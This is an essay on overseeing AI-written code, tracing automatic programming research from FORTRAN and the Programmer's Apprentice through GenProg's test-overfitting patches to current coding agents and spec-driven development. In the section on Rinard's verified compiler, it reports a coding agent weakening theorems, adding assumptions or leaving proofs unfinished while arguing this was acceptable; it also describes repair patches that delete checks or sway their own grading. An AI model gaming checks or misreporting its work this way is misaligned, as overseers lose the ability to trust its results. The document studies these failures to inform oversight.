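# Overseeing AI-written code: lessons from earlier automatic programming research

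## What automatic programming meant, and what there is to oversee

In automatic programming, a machine produces a computer program from a higher-level statement of what somebody wants. The statement may be an algebraic formula, a set of examples, a passage of logic or a paragraph of English. The generator, which produces the code, may be a compiler, a theorem prover, a repair tool or a large language model. Researchers have built generators since the early 1950s, and every kind has raised the question of what would justify running a program that no person wrote.

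### How the term moved

In 1954, "automatic programming" meant rather modest things. John Backus, who led the IBM project that produced the programming language FORTRAN, recalled in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that many programmers used the term for assemblers, which let them write short names in place of numeric instruction codes and memory addresses. Others used it for copying routines from a library, or for interpretive systems that made a computer behave like a more convenient one. The larger systems slowed the machine by a factor of five or ten, and most programmers concluded that nobody could automate efficient programming. Backus also blamed promoters for this skepticism, because they credited their systems with "almost human abilities" to understand what users needed, when closer inspection often showed that the systems did clerical tasks clumsily.

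FORTRAN translated formulas into machine instructions, and the main doubt was whether those instructions would run fast enough. Backus's group feared that programmers would reject the system if its output ran half as fast as hand-written code. This doubt was easy to settle because anyone could time compiled and hand-written programs side by side.

Compilers then became ordinary tools, and people stopped calling them automatic programming. *Approaches to Automatic Programming* (Rich and Waters, 1992) describes the field's goal as a moving target. The software engineer David Parnas, quoted in *On the persistent rumors of the programmer's imminent demise* (Mohammadi, Ghardallou and colleagues, 2023), said that automatic programming had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers already had. If Parnas was right, whoever writes the higher-level statement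 is still programming and can still get it wrong.

In the 1970s and 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers tried to give program generators knowledge. Most concentrated on deduction and knowledge of programming. After work on a system for one narrow domain, interpreting measurements from oil wells, Barstow argued in *A Perspective on Automatic Programming* that knowledge of the task mattered at least as much. Mohammadi and colleagues recount that by the end of the 1980s the goal had shrunk from replacing programmers to assisting them.

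Later tools, from the 2000s on, took on smaller jobs. *Automatic Programming* (Lyu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) surveys several, including FlashFill, which writes spreadsheet programs from a few input-output examples, and GenProg, which generates variants of a faulty program to find one that removes the fault and keeps the rest working. Language models trained on code came next. OpenAI's Codex appeared in 2021, and the tools of that period suggested a line or a small block, which the developer reviewed before accepting. Coding agents are language models that edit files, run commands and tests, and revise their code over many steps. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) dates command-line agents that work on a whole code repository without moment-to-moment direction to 2024–2025. In 2024, *Automatic Programming* described the wide use of code generated from natural language as unprecedented. *Intent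 Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) described developers who accept such code with little or no review.

### Where oversight can act

*A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming* (Balzer, 1985) describes an automatic compiler as only one part of automatic programming. A complete system also needs a way to acquire the high-level specification, a way to determine that it is the intended one, and a way, probably interactive, to translate it to a lower level that a compiler can handle.

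An overseer has something different to check in each part. During acquisition, the overseer can ask whose wishes went into the specification and which gaps the generator filled with assumptions. To determine that the specification is the intended one, somebody has to see its consequences, as worked examples or a prototype, and have the chance to object. During translation, a person can approve the design decisions or a tool can check them against the specification. Compilation is the easiest part to trust, because people can test a compiler or prove it correct once and then rely on it for every program it compiles.

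A single prompt to a coding agent can set off this whole process. The parts are still there, but nobody has to stop between them, and in particular nobody has to confirm that the specification was the intended one.

### One small function

Rich and Waters worked through the problem on a function of about fifteen lines. It checks whether a string of characters contains an octal number (base eight, with digits 0 to 7), optionally with blanks around it. The function returns the number's value if it finds one and −1 if it doesn't. Given "132", it should return 90, which is 1 × 64 + 3 × 8 + 2.

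The description leaves three choices open, though it looks complete: the data type of the result, whether a number may carry a sign, and what should happen when the value is too large for the machine. The Pascal program that Rich and Waters printed returns an integer, accepts no sign, and lets overflow occur. Refusing signs makes sense because the program returns −1 to signal "not an octal number", and a valid signed input could also have that value. Overflow is a worse problem. The largest integer in their example is 32,767 (octal 77777), and on a machine that keeps only the lowest sixteen bits of a result, the valid octal number 177777 (65,535) also comes out as −1.

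Whether that is a bug depends on the requirement, that is, on what the people concerned want the software to do. People usually state requirements informally and incompletely, and Rich and Waters count the belief that a requirement can be complete among the field's faulty assumptions. A specification is a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check a program against. One common form has a precondition, which the input must meet, and a postcondition, which must be true when the code finishes. For a string S and a result V, a simplified version runs:

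- Precondition: S is a string.
- Postcondition: if S is well formed and its digits are d₁ … dₙ, then V = d₁·8ⁿ⁻¹ + … + dₙ; otherwise V = −1.

Here "well formed" means that S contains only blanks and octal digits, with at least one digit and no blanks between digits. Rich and Waters wrote their own version in pure logic and conceded that it would be far from obvious to a reader that the formula guarantees the right value.

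Verification checks the program against the specification. The Pascal program fails that check on 177777 with sixteen-bit integers, because the postcondition requires 65,535. Validation checks the specification against the requirement, which here means finding out whether anybody wanted to enter negative numbers. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives the software engineer Barry Boehm's 1984 summary of the distinction, in which validation means asking "am I building the right product?" and verification means asking "am I building the product right?"

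Rich and Waters imagined a generator that would help with validation. In their sketch, the system reports that the function's output has no upper limit but the machine's integers do, and the user replies that the function should return −1 on overflow. This resolves the overflow question but gives −1 two meanings. When the user later asks for an optional minus sign, the system warns that −1 no longer distinguishes failure from a valid result.

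Both kinds of check need an oracle, something that determines whether an output is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the problem as distinguishing the correct behaviour for a given input from potentially incorrect behaviour. For the string "42", the oracle might be a written answer (34), the postcondition, a second program or a person working out the answer by hand. Lahiri argues that the user is the only oracle for the specification itself. Expert reviewers do not reliably notice when a specification is too weak. Lahiri describes one that GPT-4, a language model, generated for a function that finds the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both inputs, without repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", although a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

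Even if someone proves the octal function correct, the proof rests on a trusted base, which is everything the proof assumes to be right without checking, such as the proof checker, the compiler and the hardware. The function would pass a proof that treats integers as unlimited, but the compiled program could still return −1 for 177777.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Reading the code can expose a choice that nobody asked for, such as the missing overflow check, but it cannot rule out errors that the reader overlooked or that were introduced below the source code, such as by the compiler. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a malicious compiler can copy itself into every later compiler without appearing in any source file. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) extends this point to language models, where a compromise in the model's weights or runtime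 environment could pass unnoticed into every program it generates.

Testing shows how a program behaves only on the inputs someone tried. Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* gives the classic example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Each multiplication took tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Ordinary inputs can also go untested. Rich and Waters list six examples for the octal function, and the Pascal program gets them all right, but none has more than three digits, so none comes close to causing overflow.

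Comparison means running two programs on the same input. If the specification allows only one answer and the programs disagree, at least one is wrong. If they agree, they may still share a mistake. For example, two sixteen-bit versions of the octal function could both return −1 for 177777.

A proof covers every input the precondition allows, which testing cannot do, but a proof cannot show that the specification matches the requirement or that the trusted base is sound.

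A recent project used all of these on one piece of AI-written software. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes how Rinard supervised the coding agent Claude Code while it wrote a compiler, and machine-checked proofs of the compiler's correctness, in 34 days. Comparison with reference versions of test programs exposed an error in the remainder operation, where the compiled code overwrote a value it still needed. A failed proof exposed a rarer fault, in which the compiler generated no code for copying a floating-point variable from memory into a register. Either method might have found the remainder error. In the bug that matters most for oversight, the compiler put program data in a register called x18, which Apple's macOS reserves for its own use. A comparison test caught this bug, but a proof could easily have missed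 it because the formal model described the processor and had no obvious place for a rule of the operating system.

Rinard never read the verified code and, given the proofs, saw no need to. Rinard still had to trust the roughly 200 lines that define the source language, about 500 lines that model the machine, the parser, the routine that prints the final assembly text, and all the software and hardware underneath. Rinard scanned the compiler's own unverified parts and found them broadly plausible, but did not audit them rigorously. There was also reason to read the theorems, if not the code, because when a proof became difficult, the agent sometimes weakened the conclusion, added assumptions or left a part unproved, and argued that this was acceptable. Rinard points out that compilers are a favourable case because their theory is mature and the agent's training data almost certainly included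 earlier verified compilers.

### What is new about language models

Rich and Waters thought an automatic programming system could serve end users, work in any domain and run without human help, but not all three at once, since that would take expertise in every domain. Language models come close to having that expertise. They accept ordinary language and work in most domains without anyone building in the knowledge first.

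A request for code in ordinary language can have more than one meaning. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a typical model's program returns 1, 2, 3, 4, but a user who wanted every repeated number gone would expect 1, 3, 4. The program runs without error whichever result the user wanted, so the user may never learn that the request could be read two ways.

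The same prompt can also yield structurally different programs at different times, according to *The Illusion of Safety* (2026). In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the effect on coding agents. They tested three openly available models, each in two software frameworks and at two settings, and ran each combination ten times on 500 real programming tasks. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst runs of the same combination. The differences persisted at temperature 0, a setting that should in theory make a model's output repeatable. One agent solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five.

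Newer models' average grades can vary less from run to run. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build web applications over ten successive requests, repeated its evaluation three times for the commercial models. Claude Fable 5's grade had a standard deviation of 0.004, compared with about 0.025 for two other Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. But a model can earn a similar average grade each time while writing different programs, so a team that regenerates its code has to check the new version even if the old one passed.

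No one can prove the generator itself correct either, the way Rinard did for a compiler. Such a proof compares the meaning of the output with the meaning of the input, so it needs an exact definition of both, and English has no such definition. Even *Imprompt* (2026), which presents a language designed for writing programs out of prompts, offers no single formal semantics, and each compiler for the language in effect defines its own.

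What remains possible is to check each output against a specification in some other, exact language. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, call the language model "unpredictable but nearly universal" and surround it with such checks. The programmer writes only a specification; the model writes the code and the proofs, and a verifier checks them. The model must also prove that the specification is unambiguous. In symbols, if pre(x) is the precondition and q(x, o) means that output o is acceptable for input x, then

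pre(x) ∧ q(x, o₁) ∧ q(x, o₂) ⟹ o₁ = o₂.

An octal specification that left the result open for large numbers would fail here, because it would accept two different outputs for 177777. The guarantee doesn't cover running time, and Henniger and colleagues warn that a model could write code that is deliberately slow on certain inputs. It also doesn't cover whether the code does what the user needs. A function that rejects minus signs can pass every proof even if its user wanted to enter −17.

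## Incomplete requirements: the Programmer's Apprentice and Balzer's specification research

The main problem for two research programmes that began in the 1970s was the gap between a specification and its user's needs. Charles Rich, Richard Waters and Howard Shrobe proposed one, the Programmer's Apprentice, at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and Robert Balzer led the other at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Both groups assumed that people would describe what they wanted incompletely, and tried to build tools to help fill in the rest.

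### The Programmer's Apprentice

The founders imagined an assistant that would work like a knowledgeable junior programmer. As Shrobe, Katz and Davis recall in *Towards a Programmer's Apprentice (Again)* (2015), it would handle the routine parts of a program and ask only about unusual design choices, which would let it catch blunders and record the programmer's reasons. Its knowledge was to come from a library of clichés, the project's name for standard patterns that programmers combine. Some clichés were small, such as picking out the positive numbers in a sequence, and others covered whole kinds of system.

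Rich and Waters describe two parts of the project that were built as demonstrations. One, the Requirements Apprentice, helped a systems analyst turn an informal description into a formal one. In the printed session, the analyst describes a database for a university library. The tool starts with no information about libraries, but it has a cliché for repositories, with places for the items, the patrons and the staff. The analyst specifies that a library is a repository of books and that an ISBN uniquely identifies a book. The analyst then adds two operations, "unshelf", which records removing books, and "unshelf all", which removes every book with a given ISBN. The tool reports a conflict because the two operations are identical if each ISBN belongs to exactly one book, and a built-in rule marks unexplained synonyms as suspicious.

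The analyst had been using "book" to mean both a title and a physical copy. The published benchmark that Rich and Waters took the example from contains the same confusion. To separate the two meanings, the analyst runs a command that goes through the statements containing "book" and lets the analyst choose, for each one, whether to substitute "copy of book".

The tool found this error because two statements contradicted each other. If nobody had mentioned a requirement, such as fines for late returns, there would have been no contradiction to find. The tool's explanations were also poor, because the full chain of reasoning was too long to be useful and even the shortened list of premises had more than twenty entries.

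The other demonstration, KBEmacs, added cliché-level commands to a text editor. Five commands produced a 55-line Ada program that prints the repair history of a piece of equipment. The first command called up a cliché for simple reports, and the rest filled in or removed its parts. The result was ordinary source code, so the programmer could read it, edit it by hand and run it through the usual tools.

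The project never produced a practical assistant. Shrobe and colleagues call the original idea "wildly optimistic" in retrospect. Somebody had to analyse each cliché in advance, the system had to recognise it under different programming styles, and the conversation had to feel like one with a colleague. Computers in the early 1970s were also about 50,000 times less powerful than in 2015. In 2015, Shrobe and colleagues had a prototype that held a spoken conversation about copying camera images to a disk. It asked whether to go through the pixels by row or by column, then asked why and stored the answer.

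Shrobe and colleagues thought that machine learning might one day extract the clichés from existing code, and language models have since done something close to that. But language models don't keep these patterns in a library like the Apprentice's, where a person could read the conditions attached to each one.

### Six assumptions

Rich and Waters identified six myths in a popular picture of automatic programming, in which an end user writes a brief requirement and a machine equipped only with programming knowledge returns an efficient program.

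One was that the machine could do without knowledge of the user's field. Rich and Waters follow a request for an accounting system from a manager to an accounting expert, then to a systems analyst and finally to a programmer. Knowledge of accounting gradually gives way to knowledge of programming, and nobody ignorant of programming deals directly with anybody ignorant of accounting. A brief request works only if the listener can fill in what it omits. Even a language model with broad general knowledge still lacks facts specific to a single client, such as which cancelled orders the firm refunds.

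Another was that one system could serve end users in every field without human help. Current models have made Rich and Waters's objection to this largely out of date. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 projects based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, delivered software that passed every acceptance test in 67 projects, with no help after an opening round of questions to a simulated client.

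The belief that programming is a serial process, with the requirement first and the program second, has held up less well. Rich and Waters objected that users start with a vague idea, change their minds, and want advice when a small concession would make the program much faster. The Upwork records partly support this objection. When clients revealed further requirements after the initial request, on average 69% of these came up in the first quarter of the recorded conversation. Early questions could therefore have caught most of them, but almost a third came later.

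Rich and Waters expected end users to become programmers, as they had with spreadsheets, even though automatic programming was supposed to make programming disappear. They reasoned that somebody would still have to write, debug and maintain whatever the machine took as input. Derek Jones's *Specification based programming* (2026) describes almost exactly this way of working with language models. Developers fix bugs by changing the specification, and if the model keeps making a mistake, they word the specification to get around it, as programmers once worked around faulty compilers. Rich and Waters's prediction holds where people work this way, though an agent can now do much of the writing and debugging of the specification too.

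Rich and Waters rejected the prediction that large projects would also disappear once programs became short enough for a few people to handle. They argued that people would use any gain in productivity to attempt bigger systems. So far they look right. Jones expects specifications to grow large and badly organised, just as source code did. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that review capacity and system stability suffer as agents produce more code.

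The remaining myth, that a requirement can be complete, matters most for oversight, and Rich and Waters gave it their longest example.

### The cash machine and good faith

A bank wants a controller for a cash machine. A withdrawal seems easy to describe. The customer inserts a card, enters a password, and chooses an account and an amount, and the machine dispenses the money.

This leaves out the whole user interface. Somebody has to decide what instructions appear, how the customer picks an account and what acknowledgement the machine gives. A complete requirement would specify the layout of every screen and printout, or at least give criteria for judging the layouts.

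Even if the bank supplies all that, checking the password raises more questions. If the machine compares it with a central store of passwords, the bank must protect that store from its own employees. The bank also has to say how fast the check must be and what to do about tampered cards.

At the next level of detail, a complete requirement would list every way the customer, the machine, the central computer or the communication lines can go wrong, and the response to each. For instance, the line might drop after the central computer has debited the account but before the machine has released the cash.

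The bank also wants code that runs efficiently and that its staff can read and change. It could set limits on time and memory, but what it really wants is for the implementer to try to do well. The bank also cares about the price and delivery date, so it will have to trade some of these wishes against others. Rich and Waters thought these trade-offs made it very difficult, if not impossible, to state the wishes completely.

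Rich and Waters rejected the comparison of a complete requirement to a legal contract, because even under a contract, a party acting in bad faith can always cheat while keeping to the letter. They concluded that an automatic programming system must make a good-faith effort to satisfy the spirit of a requirement. It should make reasonable assumptions about whatever the requirement leaves open, rather than do the minimum that satisfies the stated parts.

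Many different programs satisfy an incomplete specification, and the generator picks one. Checking the program against the specification won't catch every bad choice, so an overseer also has to examine the generator's habits. Suppose the bank's requirement never mentions log files, and the generated controller writes each customer's password into one. Withdrawals work and pass their tests, but a conscientious programmer would not have logged the passwords, even though the requirement didn't forbid it.

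The bank's security therefore depends partly on how the generator tends to fill gaps in the specification. An overseer can't learn this from the specification itself, and has to watch the generator on many underspecified tasks and examine the choices it made on this one. Rich and Waters noticed that theorem provers have no helpful tendencies of this kind, since a prover has no bias toward even a reasonably efficient program. Language models learn from code that people wrote, so they pick up both careful and careless habits.

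Adam Chlipala (2026) would rather not depend on good faith. *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* proposes specifications so precise that a company would accept any program that meets them, even one written by its biggest competitor. Each program would come with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification. Chlipala's model is the database language SQL, in which a query describes the answer and the database engine works out how to find it. Rich and Waters had also considered an adversarial programmer, but thought the problem hopeless because they saw no practical limit to what one would need to specify.

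The disagreement is smaller than it looks. A precise specification works well when the desired result is easy to define, as with an account balance. Chlipala grants that security, privacy, ease of maintenance and usability are particularly easy to specify wrongly, and the lower layers of the cash machine consist of these requirements. Precise specifications can reduce how much an overseer has to trust the generator, but nobody has found a way to write one for everything the bank wants.

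### Balzer's group and the checking of specifications

Balzer's group began by studying existing specification manuals written in ordinary English. *Informality in Program Specifications* (Balzer, Goldman and Wile, 1977) reports that the manuals' writers left out whatever a reader could supply from context. The group built a prototype to fill in the missing information automatically. The prototype could not parse English sentences, so the researchers marked the grammar with parentheses.

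One test described a system that sends incoming messages to offices according to the keywords they contain. One instruction was to replace all line feeds with spaces, without specifying where. A program has to replace each line feed in the text of the current message with a space. The prototype listed the possible completions of each such phrase and tried them in combination. It then traced each resulting program on symbolic inputs, which stand for any message, and rejected combinations that broke general rules, for example by using an item before anything had produced it. The design called for asking the user if context could not settle an ambiguity.

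The message system needed about 61 decisions, including 22 about incomplete references and 18 about missing operands. The prototype got all but one right. The specification called for stripping punctuation before the keyword search, and the generated program then sent the offices the stripped text instead of the original message. The program was well formed, so none of the internal rules rejected it. Only someone who looked at its output or its assumptions could have noticed the error. Balzer and colleagues argued that such errors were bound to occur, as they do with human intermediaries, and that users needed extensive means of finding them.

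A second test, on scheduling a satellite channel, revealed that the description omitted how to calculate the length of each transmission. The real manual omitted it too.

These examples were small, and new ones kept exposing new problems. Someone also had to write a description of the application area before the prototype could start, which was laborious and error-prone.

The group then designed a formal specification language, Gist, which borrowed ways of speaking from English. A Gist specification could refer to the last message somebody received, or forbid sending anyone a second copy. Feather (1984) explains in *Specification and Transformation* that the designers gave up the requirement that Gist be automatically compilable. Instead, a skilled person would turn the specification into a program step by step, while a computer did the manipulation and record-keeping. This brought specifications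 closer to what people meant, but Feather admits that it made the gap between specification and program as large as possible. In 1992 Rich and Waters reported that nobody had yet built a complete Gist compiler.

Gist specifications were also hard to read. William Swartout, a member of the group, wrote a tool that paraphrased them in English, which helped even experienced Gist users find errors. The paraphrase described the fixed content of a specification but not how its parts behaved together, so another member was building a tool to trace that behaviour. The traces were hard to read too, so Swartout began work on a program to summarise them.

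Together, these projects tried or proposed most of the ways an overseer can validate a specification today. The machine can ask the user when it finds two possible readings. It can list the assumptions it made, which helps when it failed to detect a second reading. It can paraphrase the specification back to the user, or run it as a prototype so the user can try it before anyone builds the real system. Trying a prototype is the most likely of these to remind users of something they forgot to ask for.

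A coding agent can do all of this easily, but its paraphrases are weaker evidence than Swartout's. Swartout's tool translated the formal specification into English, so the English described what was in the specification. When an agent summarises its own work, the same model writes the code and the summary separately, and the summary can be wrong about the code. An overseer who relies on the summary still needs to run the program.

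### Whether the specification can come first, or be in English

Swartout and Balzer argued in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (1982) that nobody can finish a specification before implementation begins, for two reasons. First, the available technology may force a change to the specification. For example, a programmer who stores a stack (a list that grows and shrinks at one end) in a fixed-size array limits its depth. Second, implementation can suggest additions. A programmer who builds an editor's search command on an existing pattern-matching routine may find that the routine handles wildcards and decide to offer them to users. The paper's main example was the controller for a package router.

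If they were right, approving a specification at the start is not enough, because some of the decisions it needs haven't been made yet. A human programmer who has to set a limit on the stack can ask the client, but a coding agent may pick one and carry on, and the approved specification will no longer describe the program. To address this, Jones proposes updating the specification from the record of each coding session, then regenerating the software and testing it.

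In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1978), Dijkstra objected to putting instructions in English at all. He argued that moving work to the machine does not necessarily make life easier for people, because communicating with the machine is also work, and a bad interface can add to the labour on both sides. He wrote that Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial, and that modern mathematics depended on formal symbols. Formal texts have to obey a few simple rules that exclude a great deal of nonsense. Dijkstra thought that the naturalness people see in their native language is mostly the ease of making statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

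Balzer and colleagues had answered much of this a year earlier. They wrote that every specification starts out informal, and that the choice is whether to let a computer help with the informal version or leave it in somebody's head. A tool that asks questions and records its assumptions may translate the specification into formal language more reliably than a person would. Rich and Waters added that informality is useful in itself, since people handle complexity by starting with a description that is almost right and then correcting it.

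Dijkstra also suspected that machines programmed in English would be as difficult to build as to use, and guessed that building them well enough might take a few thousand years. Language models have proved that guess wrong. His point about hidden nonsense has held up better, and Lahiri's example of removing duplicates from a list illustrates it.

*On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, makes this case mathematically. Formal specification languages are in effect parts of English, so producing correct programs from English can be no easier than producing them from formal specifications, which is intractable in general. But this result concerns the worst cases, which human programmers face too. The article is more persuasive when it argues that natural language belongs in the discussions where developers and users work out the requirements.

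### What coding agents do with incomplete requirements

Rich and Waters wanted that conversation to include the generator. Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether coding agents can do their part in it, usually by making a clear task vague or incomplete and measuring what information an agent recovers. *ClarEval* (2026), for example, has a model rewrite programming problems to omit constraints or replace exact terms with vague ones. It instructs the agents to ask whenever a request is ambiguous, so it measures how well they ask when told to.

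Li and colleagues' Upwork benchmark has the same limit but is much closer to real commissions. The coding agent receives an incomplete request and some files. It then questions a client played by another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which has the full requirements. A supervisor model checks every reply for accuracy and completeness. When the agent has no more questions, the benchmark copies its conversation into two runs. In one, the agent builds the software. In the other, it answers about five questions on what the client wanted, and earns full marks, half marks or nothing for each. Because the runs are separate, these questions cannot reveal requirements to the agent that is building.

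| Model | Projects passing all tests | Score on requirement questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |

The weakest of the nine models passed 39% of the projects. With 100 tasks, the differences among the top three are within the margin of error. Across the nine models, those that understood the requirements better also delivered more working software (a correlation of 0.89), though generally stronger models might be better at both. The scores don't show that agents understand more than they can build, because a project fails if a single test fails, whereas the question score gives credit for each part.

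The simulated client is also easier to deal with than a real one. It can answer any question the requirements cover, and those requirements never change. Because the agent asks all its questions before writing any code, it cannot raise the kind of problem Swartout and Balzer described, which appears only during implementation.

Unless told to ask, agents often proceed without asking about missing requirements. According to *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026), they fill gaps with their own assumptions, return code that appears to answer the request, and have trouble recognising missing information even when asking would improve the result. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) points out that most earlier tests of clarification involved single functions or small repairs, where a wrong guess does local damage. In a project built from scratch, a wrong guess can affect the architecture and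 every interface. Because users have limited patience and can't answer every question, *Asking What Matters* (2026) measured how much different kinds of information contribute to success, and used the results to design training for agents that ask.

The EPIC framework instead helps people find the gaps first, with 40 recommended practices for writing specifications and plans. It belongs to a movement called spec-driven development, in which a written specification guides the agent. Agarwal and colleagues found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public code repositories. Almost all of these repositories adopted them in 2025 or later. The researchers also examined 266 active and popular repositories, analysed discussions on Reddit and interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for the method. Practitioners reported that agents behaved more reliably but that the method required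 more planning and review. They used written specifications selectively, mainly for new features.

These are self-reports, and most other studies of the method are small. One covered four projects and another a course with 14 students. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that individual developers may benefit because they have to work out what they want before delegating, which is the effect the Requirements Apprentice had on its analyst. They also found that describing the implementation in detail may help the agent, but the description goes out of date as the code changes. Participants mostly reported comparing the description with the code only when they finished a change.

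The agent often writes the specification as well. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* built a working coding agent from a 926-word specification that a language model had written. A specification this short is enough only because the generator already encodes much of what a coding agent does. With GitHub's Spec Kit, a popular tool for the method, the agent drafts the specification from a brief description and the developer reviews it.

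That review may be the only point at which a person decides what the software should do, and it is easy to skip. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) found 27 prompts in eight student projects that asked the agent to write a specification. The median prompt was 120 words long, and one read, in full, "you can write the spec". Students committed 14% of the specifications together with the code they described, so the project's history shows no separate approval. They edited only 12% of the specifications after implementation had started.

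## Tests as the only specification: GenProg and today's coding agents

Many teams rely on a test suite instead of writing a specification. A test suite gives the right answer for only some inputs. Human developers usually handle the other inputs sensibly because they know what the program is for. In the 2010s, researchers on automated program repair built generators guided only by which tests passed.

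### How GenProg searches for a repair

The best known of these tools, GenProg, repairs programs written in C. It needs the source code, at least one test that fails because of the bug, and a set of tests that the program already passes. The failing tests stand for the bug, and the passing tests stand for everything the repair must preserve. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, describe a search modelled on biological evolution:

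1. GenProg runs the tests and records which statements each one executes. A statement that only failing tests reach gets a weight of 1.0, any other statement that a test reaches gets 0.1, and the rest get 0.
2. It picks a statement at random according to these weights. With equal probability, it deletes the statement, inserts another one before it, or replaces it. GenProg never writes new code, so every inserted statement is a copy from elsewhere in the same program.
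3. It applies each candidate patch and runs the failing tests plus a random sample of the passing ones. The candidate's score is the number of tests it passes, with the originally failing tests counting double.
4. Candidates with high scores are more likely to survive. GenProg combines them in pairs by joining their lists of edits and dropping each edit with a probability of one half, then mutates the results again.
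5. The search ends when a candidate passes every test or the time runs out.

The 2012 evaluation covered 105 bugs in eight open-source programs with 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. GenProg repaired 55 of them. The experiment cost $403 in rented computing, or $7.32 per repair, and a successful run took 96 minutes on average.

Le Goues and colleagues compared GenProg to outsiders who submit fixes to companies for a reward. One company, the backup provider Tarsnap, had paid an average of $17 for each fix that was more than cosmetic. But Tarsnap's developers reviewed every submission by hand, whereas Le Goues and colleagues counted a bug among their 55 if any patch for it passed the tests.

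### Re-running the patches

Three years later, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked GenProg's published patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They applied each patch, recompiled the program, ran it on the published test inputs and compared the output with the correct output. A patch is called plausible if it passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct. Only 110 of GenProg's 414 patches were plausible, and only 5 were correct. Those 5 fixed 2 of the 105 bugs.

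Most of the other 304 patches passed because the test scripts never compared the program's output with the correct output. For libtiff, an image-processing library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error. Of GenProg's 155 accepted patches for libtiff, 137 gave wrong output on the same inputs used to accept them.

The script that ran the tests for PHP, a web programming language, was itself written in PHP. GenProg's test harness ran this script on the patched interpreter, so each patch could affect its own grading. The harness also checked only part of the exit code, so if a patch made the interpreter crash badly enough, the crash counted as a pass. Only 29 of the PHP patches passed once the outputs were compared properly.

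The remaining patches had a problem that better scripts would not have fixed. Of the 110 plausible ones, 104 were equivalent to deleting a single statement or block, or to making the program return or exit early. Typically, only one test used the broken feature, so removing the feature made every test pass. In libtiff, for example, a check for integer overflow rejected something it should have allowed. One test covered that error, but no test made sure the check stopped real overflows. The generated patches removed the check, which brought back a known vulnerability that let a remote attacker run code on the machine.

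Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It deletes statements, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early. On the same 105 bugs, Kali produced plausible patches for 27 and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. The researchers did not recommend Kali for fixing bugs, but its patches often pointed to the lines that needed changing.

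They also tested whether better tests would help GenProg. They corrected the scripts and added a new test to expose each bad patch. GenProg then found 13 more patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After they added tests to expose those too, it found none. One likely reason is that most of the bugs had only one failing test, so a partial repair scored no better than the original program and the scores could not guide the search. This was still an improvement for an overseer, because returning no patch is safer than returning a wrong one.

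Qi and colleagues concluded that a test suite can be good enough for human developers but too weak for a machine that generates patches. A developer who saw libtiff produce a ruined image would not submit the patch, so libtiff's test scripts did not need to check for that. Rich and Waters had argued that a generator must make a good-faith effort where the requirements don't specify what to do, and GenProg had no way to do this.

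### Held-out tests

A direct way to measure this problem is to repair a program with one set of tests and grade it with another. Smith, Barr and colleagues, including Le Goues, who had led the GenProg evaluation, did this in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015). They used 998 faulty programs that students had submitted for six small assignments in a first programming course. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the task description, and a tool generated most of the other from a model solution.

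Every GenProg patch in the main experiment passed all the instructor's tests that the tool had been given, but the median patch passed only 75% of the second suite. This is overfitting to tests, where code passes the tests used to produce it but fails the requirement behind them. If the original program already passed most of its tests, GenProg's patch was more likely to break something than to fix it.

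The students' own final fixes also overfitted, failing some of the held-out tests. The students could see how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, but not the tests themselves. Neither repair tool did significantly better than the students, and neither did worse. The students were beginners writing programs of about twenty lines, so the comparison is weak evidence about professionals, but it shows that having a human write the code doesn't rule out overfitting.

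The source of the tests also mattered. Patches built with the instructor's tests did much better on the generated suite than patches built with the generated suite did on the instructor's tests. Both suites were thorough, but the instructor wrote tests from the requirements, while the tool generated them from the branches of one program.

### How many wrong candidates pass

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, counted how many candidate patches pass the tests and how many of those are correct. They started from GenProg's 105 bugs and removed 36 that were deliberate changes to the software rather than bugs. They let two newer tools, SPR and Prophet, keep searching for up to 12 hours after finding a first plausible (test-passing) patch. The table shows SPR's results in its standard configuration for the 24 bugs that some version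 of the tools could in principle fix.

| Programs | Plausible patches | Correct patches | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP (8,471 tests) | 197 | 15 | 7.6% |
| All others (12 to 773 tests each) | 2,558 | 8 | 0.3% |

Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's much larger test suite. For three of the PHP bugs, only correct patches passed the tests.

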